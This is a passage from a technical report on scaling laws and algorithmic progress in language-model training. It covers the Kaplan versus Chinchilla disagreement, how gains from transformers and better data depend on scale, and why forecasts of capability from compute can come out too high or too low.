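The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dividing compute differently, because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix, and stored its weights more precisely during training. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, the optimizer and storage changes alone clearly lowered the loss. A smaller experiment isolates the effect better. For 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the new rule gives about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close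 to each size with matching settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the division contributed at full size. With the corrected coefficients given below, moving from Gopher to Chinchilla raises the network term from 0.050 to 0.081 and lowers the text term from 0.132 to 0.075, so the loss falls by 0.026, or a little over 1%. Although this drop is small, the best division has a compute-equivalent gain of about 2 over Gopher's.

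The gain is larger for a developer who follows Kaplan's rule exactly. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. On a log scale, that is about a sixth of the algorithmic progress they reconstruct up to 2023. In their calculation, the two rules perform about equally well within the range that Kaplan tested, and the gain grows with compute beyond it.

### Why the two laws disagreed

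Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all their models and treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than if the schedule had been set to end there. This would make training on less text look less effective than it is. The explanation is plausible, but two studies in 2024 found that the schedule made little difference to the best division of compute between model size and training text.

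Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because the trends looked cleaner without it. In a large model the omission hardly matters, but in a small one the table can make up most of the network. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to DeepMind's models:

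total parameters = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

Here N excludes the embedding parameters. When N is one million, the full model has about 5.7 million parameters, so N leaves out 83% of them. When N is one billion, it leaves out less than 5%. Between these two sizes, N grows 1,000-fold while the full model grows only about 180-fold, which makes the best model size appear to grow faster than it does.

Pearce and Song then assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and simulated Kaplan's study, using his method of counting parameters and his range of model sizes. The simulation gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. So the same training runs can support either law, depending on whether the researcher counts the embeddings.

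Porian and colleagues tested the explanations with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected his method one step at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. R² measures how closely the fitted line follows the points, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size | R² |
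|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.993 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.998 |
| Optimizer settings tuned to each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.997 |

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and his colleagues' raw estimate was 0.88. They lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. The last layer converts the network's output into probabilities for each possible token, and ignoring it understated the compute of the smallest models by about 90%. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size. Some small models should have finished training before it ended, so they needed extra text to get through it. The batch size was also too large for small models, so they received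 too few updates.

These faults all shrink as models grow, so they distorted Kaplan's smallest runs the most and tilted the line his team fitted. Developers then extended that line to models more than a hundred times larger than any in the study, where a modest error in the exponent became a large error in model size. Porian and colleagues avoided this error without training any large models. At Chinchilla's compute, their final fit gives an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

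### Errors in the published Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla study also had a mistake, in its formula rather than in its recommendation to use more text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), an Epoch AI replication, recovered the results of 240 runs from the position and colour of dots in one of DeepMind's charts. Refitting the formula to those points gave noticeably different coefficients.

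| | Published fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The fitting program averaged the errors over all runs when it should have summed them. This made the measured improvement at each step too small, so the program stopped early. Borgeaud, one of the study's lead researchers, confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. It reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

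The original paper contained a sign of the error, because its published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter while its other two methods gave about 20. Chinchilla itself was trained at about 20, and the corrected fit gives about the same. Because DeepMind had estimated this ratio in several ways, the faulty formula did not lead it to train the wrong model.

The mistake matters more for a forecast of loss. At 10^26 FLOP with the best division of compute, the published coefficients give a loss of 1.79 and the corrected ones give 1.88. The two fits use the same formula and largely the same experiments but differ by about 5%, mostly because of the floor. This correction also goes in the reassuring direction, since a developer using the published coefficients would have expected a better model than the corrected fit predicts.

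Besiroglu and colleagues found that even the corrected fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. The formula itself may also be wrong far from the fitted runs. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), its error at the greatest distance from those runs was about six times that of an alternative formula, although the two did about equally well in another comparison.

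### A close fit to the wrong rule

In experiments by Porian and colleagues, Kaplan's faulty set-up produced a line with an R² of 0.999, slightly better than the 0.997 of the fully corrected set-up. Goodness of fit would therefore have given a forecaster no reason to prefer the corrected line. Kaplan's line was straight because the faults changed smoothly with model size.

Checking the loss curve might not have exposed the problem either. Kaplan's method made the small models' losses too high and their compute too low. These errors almost cancelled on a plot of loss against compute, so the curve from the faulty set-up lay close to the one from the tuned set-up, even though the two set-ups implied very different models for a large compute budget.

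Porian and colleagues found some evidence for a better test. A curve with a floor extrapolated well for their tuned set-up and poorly for the others, so they suggested that a predictable loss is a sign of good local tuning. They checked this with one larger run, at 8 × 10^19 FLOP, so it may not hold at the frontier. A well-tuned recipe can also still be worse than one that nobody has tried.

A developer in 2021 could have trained a series of increasingly large models by Kaplan's rule, extrapolated to Gopher's budget, and correctly predicted the capabilities of the resulting model. But that forecast would have underestimated what the budget could produce, since Chinchilla exceeded it without more chips or a new architecture. A safety decision that treats a given amount of compute as a given level of capability depends on estimating what that compute can produce, not just what one training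 method will produce with it.

Finding the better rule can take little compute. The tuned experiment by Porian and colleagues, including the search for good optimizer settings, took about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute. It helped that they already knew the answer they were trying to explain. But an automated system could repeat this kind of search many times in small runs, and any one search could make an existing forecast too low.

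## From recurrent networks to transformers: gains that grow with scale

The Chinchilla correction changed how developers divided compute between a transformer and its training text. The transformer was itself an earlier change. Before it appeared in 2017, the standard language model was a recurrent network, usually an LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. A transformer's attention layers let each token draw directly on every earlier token in the passage. The transformer's advantage seems to grow with the size of the training run, so a forecaster who compared the two only in small runs would have underestimated it.

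### Exponents across architectures

Researchers disagree on whether a new architecture changes the scaling exponent or only shifts the error curve. Hestness and colleagues found in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that better models lowered the whole curve but left its slope much the same. Their language models were all recurrent, so the comparison did not include transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study of machine translation that also found little change in the exponent, and a 2021 study of speech audio in which transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs.

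Kaplan and colleagues trained both LSTMs and transformers for their 2020 scaling study. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as the transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, where text from further back helps prediction. The transformers' measured advantage therefore depends partly on how long the test passages are. Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures and found that the best one at one size was not always the best at another.

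Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network. Gundlach and colleagues judged from earlier comparisons that this design at most halves the compute needed, and they treated the gain of 2 as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies that found larger gains, which keep rising with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile, since the larger gain belongs to the smaller run, but both contradict a constant factor of 2. A comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the work by Gundlach and colleagues, suggests that some comparisons came out low because mixture-of-experts and dense models need different amounts of text per active parameter. A fair test therefore has to give each its own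 best ratio at the same compute.

State-space models have a fixed-size memory, like LSTMs, but are much faster to train. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) found that the loss of one such model followed nearly the same curve as a well-tuned transformer's, up to about 1.3 billion parameters. A match over such a limited range of sizes can't rule out a small difference in scaling exponent, which can matter a great deal in a frontier run.

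### How the gain grows with compute

Suppose two recipes share the same floor. The old one has a reducible loss of A1·C^(−b1) and the new one A2·C^(−b2). A run of the new recipe with compute C matches a run of the old recipe with compute C′ when:

A1·C′^(−b1) = A2·C^(−b2)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain, G:

G(C) = C′/C = (A1/A2)^(1/b1) · C^(b2/b1 − 1)

Only the last factor depends on the size of the run. If b1 and b2 are equal, its exponent is zero and the gain is constant. If b2 is larger, the gain grows as a power of compute.

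If b1 = 0.050 and b2 = 0.055, their ratio is 1.1, so the gain grows as C^0.1, or by 26% for every tenfold increase in compute. A gain of 1.25 at 10^20 FLOP then becomes 1.25 × 10^0.5, or about 4, at 10^25 FLOP. A developer who measured 1.25 and assumed it was constant would underestimate the large run's effective compute by a factor of 3.2.

How fast the gain grows with compute depends on the ratio of the exponents, not the difference between them. With exponents of 0.150 and 0.155, a gain of 1.25 at 10^20 FLOP would reach only 1.8 at 10^25. When the exponent is low, extra compute lowers the loss very slowly, so matching even a slight improvement in loss takes a lot of compute.

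For the same reason, a growing gain is hard to detect in small runs. At an exponent of 0.050, a gain of 1.25 lowers the reducible loss by only 1.1%. To detect the growth, the developer has to measure differences of about that size at several scales, with both recipes equally well tuned at each.

The formula also requires the two recipes to have the same floor. In principle they do, because the floor comes from the randomness of the text. But an architecture that can't use some of the information in a passage may level off at a higher loss. Once the other architecture's loss fell below that level, no amount of compute would let the first one match it, and the gain would have no finite value.

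### When a small-scale win vanishes

The two curves cross where the gain equals 1:

C* = (A2/A1)^(1/(b2 − b1))

In the example, the steeper recipe overtakes the old one at about 10^19 FLOP. Below that it is worse, so a developer who tried it at 10^18 FLOP would probably discard it.

If a new recipe has a lower exponent than the old one, its gain shrinks as compute grows. For example, if a recipe has an exponent of 0.045 and halves the compute needed at 10^20 FLOP, its gain shrinks by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute. The table compares both new recipes with the old one.

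| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain, exponent 0.055 | Gain, exponent 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 10^20 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10^23 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10^25 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

In a test at 10^20 FLOP, the recipe with the lower exponent looks clearly better. By 10^23 FLOP it no longer has an advantage over the old recipe, and at 10^25 FLOP the recipe with the higher exponent has about six times its effective compute.

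Reversals like this probably happen in practice. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers in small runs, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but not sufficiently large ones. A developer who picks recipes by small tests will therefore tend to keep some that work poorly at scale and reject some that would have worked well. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) raises this problem for automated AI researchers with small experiment budgets.

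A recipe that the developer rejects doesn't affect the forecast, and one that does worse than expected at full size makes the forecast too high. The worrying case for safety is a recipe whose advantage grows quickly with scale. The developer adopts it because it looks slightly better in small tests, but it is far better at full size, so the forecast is too low.

### The historical record

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated the pace of improvement from published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. It adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each year's advances multiplied the effective size of the network and of the training text by a constant factor. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of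 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extrapolating that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of a factor of about 22,000. The researchers never observed a gain that large between any two models, and they warned that the extrapolation doesn't account for how gains depend on scale. They also tried versions of the formula in which the exponents changed, in some cases over time, and these predicted the held-out results nearly as well. The data therefore can't show whether progress shifted the scaling curve sideways or changed its slope.

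Their estimate for the transformer has the same limitation. They estimated its gain over earlier architectures at 7.2 for a run of 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, and at 6.6 for a run of 10^22 FLOP. But their formula used the same exponents for transformers and older networks, so they could hardly have detected a gain that rose steeply with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues tested for such a rise directly. They trained a one-layer LSTM, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer without four later refinements, each at sizes from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They used the same web text and tokenizer for all the models and tuned the learning rate for each architecture. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the best losses and fitted a power law to the results.

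The exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows even within these small runs, and it reaches about 77-fold when the fitted lines are extended to the compute typical of 2017. The two lines cross at around 10^13 FLOP when extended to lower compute, an amount one modern AI chip can perform in less than a second.

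Gundlach and colleagues next added up the improvements they could account for, at the compute typical of a notable model in 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP):

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The two changes whose gains depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might give only about a 20-fold gain. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from developers training ever larger models with a few old ideas.

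The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data could explain part of the difference, and so could the assumed gain of 2 from mixture-of-experts. Replacing that 2 with the figure of 7 cited by Forethought would raise the total to nearly 12,000 and make scale-dependent changes even more important.

The figure of 352 is also calculated from the LSTM's budget: a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP using 352 times less compute. A developer making a forecast knows the new recipe's budget instead, and wants to know how much compute the old recipe would need to match it. On the fitted lines, an LSTM would need several thousand times more compute to match a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The two ratios are similar when the exponents are close, but here they differ by about a factor of ten.

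The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the LSTM's line by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it.

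Uneven tuning could also have changed the slopes of the lines, as it did in Kaplan's study. Gundlach and colleagues found little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent. On the other hand, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which limited how much transformers could benefit from the longer memory that Kaplan's study identified as their advantage. The claim that the transformer's gain grows with compute seems well supported, but the size of that gain at the frontier is known only roughly.

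### Estimates of the yearly rate

Estimates of how fast training methods improve range from about 1.2-fold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things.

The lowest estimates come from work that looks at the model alone. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public model recipes with text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained each combination using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain in total, or about 24% a year, and newer data gave more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, estimates a similar 30% a year for improvements to the core training algorithm since the transformer, though its author claims no expertise in training language models. Patel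 and Han's fixed budget also means their estimate includes little of the benefit from recipes that need larger runs.

Estimates based on the capabilities of finished models are higher because they also count gains from data and post-training. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guesses a gain of about 4.5-fold a year on tasks such as software engineering, and somewhat under threefold on loss alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale, found rates that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

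*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. For each of a series of capability scores, it identified the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through those models from 2023 to 2025. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in training compute per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold.

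| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Model recipes alone, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over an LSTM as budgets grow, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | Performance on tasks, including post-training | 4.5 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 |
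| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Least compute to match an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

A catch-up rate measures how quickly others can reproduce a capability after a leading model has reached it. They can copy known methods, train on a stronger model's outputs and avoid the first developer's waste. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objects that the 60-fold figure depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute for their capability that their successors look unusually efficient. That may explain some of it, but several capability levels without those models still show compute savings of 16- to 26-fold a year. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks.

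Even the middle estimates are fragile, because most fits assume that every company has equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by as much as a factor of nine, or raise it.

Efficiency also improves more slowly when compute is held fixed. Using figures from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 when compute grew as it actually did, but only every 13 months when compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Even at fixed compute, nearly all the progress came from the switch to transformers.

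### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale-dependence probably distorts companies' own estimates very little. His subject is whether AI systems could improve their own algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating without more chips. Many models of this depend on a ratio:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

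If r is high enough, each round of improvement speeds up the next. But if past efficiency gains came partly from larger training runs, the past value of r is too high for a period when compute stays nearly constant. Davidson accepts this objection but disputes how much it matters.

He illustrates the point with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms in 2026. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms, matching the new model would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a gain of 3.3. To remove the effect of larger runs, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The usual calculation overstates this gain by a third. The error would be far larger if the company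 compared recipes from many years apart, with a thousandfold increase in compute between them.

More frequent comparisons reduce the error further. Davidson's numbers imply that the gain grows as C^0.26. Suppose the same improvement arrived in four equal steps and the company compared each quarter's recipe with the previous quarter's. Only one quarter's growth in compute would then inflate each step's measured gain, and the overstatement for the whole year would fall from 33% to about 7%.

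This is a good reply to the objection about r if companies measure progress this way, as Davidson guesses they do. It is less useful for forecasting a large run, because the forecaster needs to know the gain at a much larger size than the tests, whereas Davidson needs the gain at constant compute. If a gain grows as C^0.26 and the developer measures it in runs with a thousandth of the planned run's compute, the gain in the planned run will be six times the measured one. Comparing recipes every few months doesn't correct this error unless some of the comparisons are made near full size.

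Multiplying the quarterly gains together also understates how much better the current recipe is than an old reference model's, because the product leaves out any later growth in the gains from older improvements. The same practice that gives Davidson a nearly unbiased rate of progress would lead a company to underestimate its effective compute.

### The data that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be scaling ladders for several successive frontier recipes, all measured on the same text. If each recipe's gain over the last stayed level up to the largest runs, developers could safely apply a gain measured at one scale to larger runs. If the gain grew with scale, they could use the slope to estimate how much to add. Davidson's downscaled run, which trains the new recipe with the old model's compute, would separate algorithmic improvement from the effect of size. In his example,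 this run would cost a third as much as the new model. Smaller pairs of runs would also help if they covered a wide enough range of scales.

Frontier companies are best placed to produce this evidence, and Davidson asks them to publish it. The missing data matters for more than forecasts of single training runs. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli simulated the feedback loop that Davidson discusses and found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than uncertainty about all the other parameters combined.

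Companies have a commercial reason to keep such results private. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold details that might help its competitors move faster. Kaplan also remarks that companies rarely share data like the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have now published. Those curves plot loss over time, so they combine the effects of greater compute and changes in recipe. To separate the two, an outsider would also need the training compute behind each point and the loss that an older recipe would have reached with the same compute.

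## Data curation and synthetic data: changing the curve without changing the model

A developer can change the scaling curve by changing only the training text. In the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the only explicit data variable is D, the number of training tokens. The formula treats every token as new and equally useful, so text quality affects only the fitted constants. Better text can lower B, which shifts the curve, or raise β, which makes it steeper. It can also lower E. When a model is trained on one kind of text and tested on another, its loss can level off above the lowest achievable loss, and training text that better matches the test text narrows that gap.

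### Choosing which examples to keep

When error falls very slowly with more data, most of the added examples must be redundant. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether discarding redundant examples could make error fall faster than the usual power law. They first worked out the theory for a perceptron, a very simple network that sorts inputs into two classes. When its training examples are chosen at random, its error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. A short trial run can rank the examples by difficulty, with the hardest closest to the boundary between the classes.

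If the developer trains on a fixed fraction of the examples, always the hardest, the error falls exponentially at first but then returns to the same power law. To keep the error falling exponentially, the developer has to keep a smaller fraction as the collection grows. In the long run, the gain is therefore at best constant if the fraction is fixed, but can keep growing if the fraction shrinks. This selection reduces the number of examples used for training, but the developer still has to collect a much larger pool to choose from.

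The ranking also has to be accurate. In the theory, if the trial run places the boundary 10 degrees away from its true position, keeping less than 24% of a very large collection brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

Sorscher and colleagues then trained image classifiers on three data sets and found that error did fall faster than a power law over the range they tested. On ImageNet, the largest of the three, they could drop only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, and most ranking methods that had worked on small data sets did poorly. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods of this kind fail when the developer keeps 30% of the data or less, where the theory predicts the largest gains. An exponential improvement for large language models therefore remains a theoretical possibility.

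### Repeating scarce text

Strict selection leaves less text, so a long run has to go through it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure what repeated text is worth. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

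U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens.

| Passes through the corpus | Tokens processed (billions) | Equivalent in new tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 372 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 1,048 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 1,489 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,600 |

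Repeated text is almost as good as new text for up to four passes. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained only on new text. After about 16 passes, the benefit of more repetition falls quickly. The formula overestimates the value of repeated text when the number of passes is large, since the loss of some models that made 44 passes started to rise during training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do.

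The small runs used to make a forecast may use each document once, while the large run repeats many of them. *InfoLaw* (2026) found that ordinary scaling laws predict well when data isn't repeated but poorly when developers give high-quality text more weight and repeat it. A forecast that ignores repetition will be too high.

Repetition can also lead a developer to choose the wrong data mix. Suppose a developer has one billion tokens of excellent text and plans a 100-billion-token run in which this text makes up 10% of the data. The full run will go through the text ten times. A test run one-sixteenth as long, with the same 10% share, won't complete even one pass. The test therefore won't show how much repetition hurts the model, and the developer will probably choose too large a share of this text.

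Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured this error in *Repetition Mismatch* by mixing a small set of Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best mix in the short run was 85 percentage points away from the best mix in the full run. When they also cut the short run's Wikipedia set to a sixteenth of its size, so that both runs repeated it equally often, the error fell to 10 points. The correction helped less for small models and increased the error for one with 30 million parameters. Fitting a trend to uncorrected runs of two lengths worked about as well for the largest model, but those runs used 19% of the full run's tokens.

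The right number of repeats depends on the text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models benefit from more passes over text they predict well, and that the amount of unique text made almost no difference over the range tested.

### How strict a filter should be

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that the best filter depends on how long the developer trains. They trained models that match images to captions, using a pool of 128 million pairs from the web. A popular filter keeps only the 10% of pairs whose image and caption match best. After 128 million training samples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered pool scored on average 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tasks than models trained on the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million samples, models trained on the whole pool did better.

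By that point the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times. In the law that Goyal and colleagues fitted, an exponent measures how much the model still learns from a pair, and this exponent halves after a certain number of repeats. The model therefore eventually learns less from good data it has seen many times than from poorer data it has seen less often.

Larger language models also need looser filters, even before repetition becomes a problem. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The best share of the text to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute.

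In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared models trained on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with models trained on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst models with little compute but the best with enough compute. Large models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order. Extrapolating from samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that an unfiltered archive of 240 trillion tokens would start to give better models than a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute they cite for the largest pretraining runs, so filters should remain useful for some time.

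These results seem to contradict the advice of Sorscher and colleagues to select more strictly as data grows, but they concern a different balance between compute and data. A developer whose pool of raw data grows can select more strictly without running out, but one with more compute and the same pool has to accept lower-quality text or repeat the good text.

A filter tuned on small runs will therefore help less at full size than those runs suggest, and a forecast based on its measured gain will be too high. The forecast will be too low if the developer builds the ladder with one strict filter and then trains the large model with a looser one that suits its size, even though neither the architecture nor the planned compute has changed.

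### Text written by models

Developers who run short of good text can have a model write more. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to test two ways of doing this. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages, either as clear encyclopaedic prose or as questions and answers. In the second, it wrote new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web. With large data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times sooner than models trained on web text alone.

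That gain depended on the mixture. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone gave a clearly higher loss. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Using a stronger model to write the text did not necessarily help, since text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion.

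Kang and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and their fits suggest that larger models benefit less from a high share of synthetic text. The speed-up also counts only training compute and leaves out the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Generating a token with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP, more than twice the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on that token. The extra compute is relatively small if the trained model is much larger than the model that generates the text.

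The mixtures with rewritten text also had a lower fitted floor than web text alone. Estimates of the floor are uncertain, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a data gain measured on small runs stays constant in larger ones.

Training on model output can also flatten the curve. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, started from the fact that natural text contains a few very common items and a great many rare ones. The i-th most common item has a probability roughly proportional to i^(−s), where s is greater than 1. A model's output contains too few of the rare items. The model saw few of them in training, and developers usually set it to avoid unlikely tokens when it writes. If the output contains only the k most common items, the error of a simple learner trained on T samples is roughly:

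error ≈ T^(−(1−1/s)) + k^(−(s−1))

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the curve flattens once T reaches about k^s. With s = 1.5 and k = 1,000, that happens at about 32,000 samples, and further samples from the same source barely reduce the error. If each new model learns only from the previous model's output, every generation adds another error term that more data can't remove.

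Dohmatob and colleagues saw the same flattening when they repeatedly fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages. They also trained a small transformer to find greatest common divisors. When it learned only from another model's answers, it failed to master some cases that it had learned from correct data.

A little real data can end the plateau. If a share p of the samples is real, the theory predicts that the error starts to fall again at about k^s/p samples, which is about 1.6 million in the example above with 2% real data. In the Llama 2 experiment, mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the damage. The theory predicts full recovery only if every question has one right answer, and the effect is weaker for ordinary text, where many continuations are possible.

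The good results with rewritten pages are compatible with this theory if rewriting preserves rare content. A rewritten page still contains the unusual facts of the original, while a synthetic textbook chapter contains mostly what the model that wrote it had already learned. Kang and colleagues found the kind of losses the theory predicts when they trained models on textbooks, but not when they used rewritten pages. However, they tested only one generation of synthetic text.

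A plateau can make a forecast too high or too low. If all the runs on the ladder end before the curve flattens, the forecast will be too high. If the corpus includes some real text and the ladder ends on the plateau, the large run may start improving again, which would make the forecast too low.

### How much progress came from data

Patel and Han compared model recipes and public corpora from 2019 to 2025 and found that, at 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. The model recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, came from scrapes of the wider web, filtered by a classifier trained to recognise text that improves models.

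The gains from the data and from the model were largely independent. The sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a developer could get most of the benefit of a better corpus without adopting a particular architecture.

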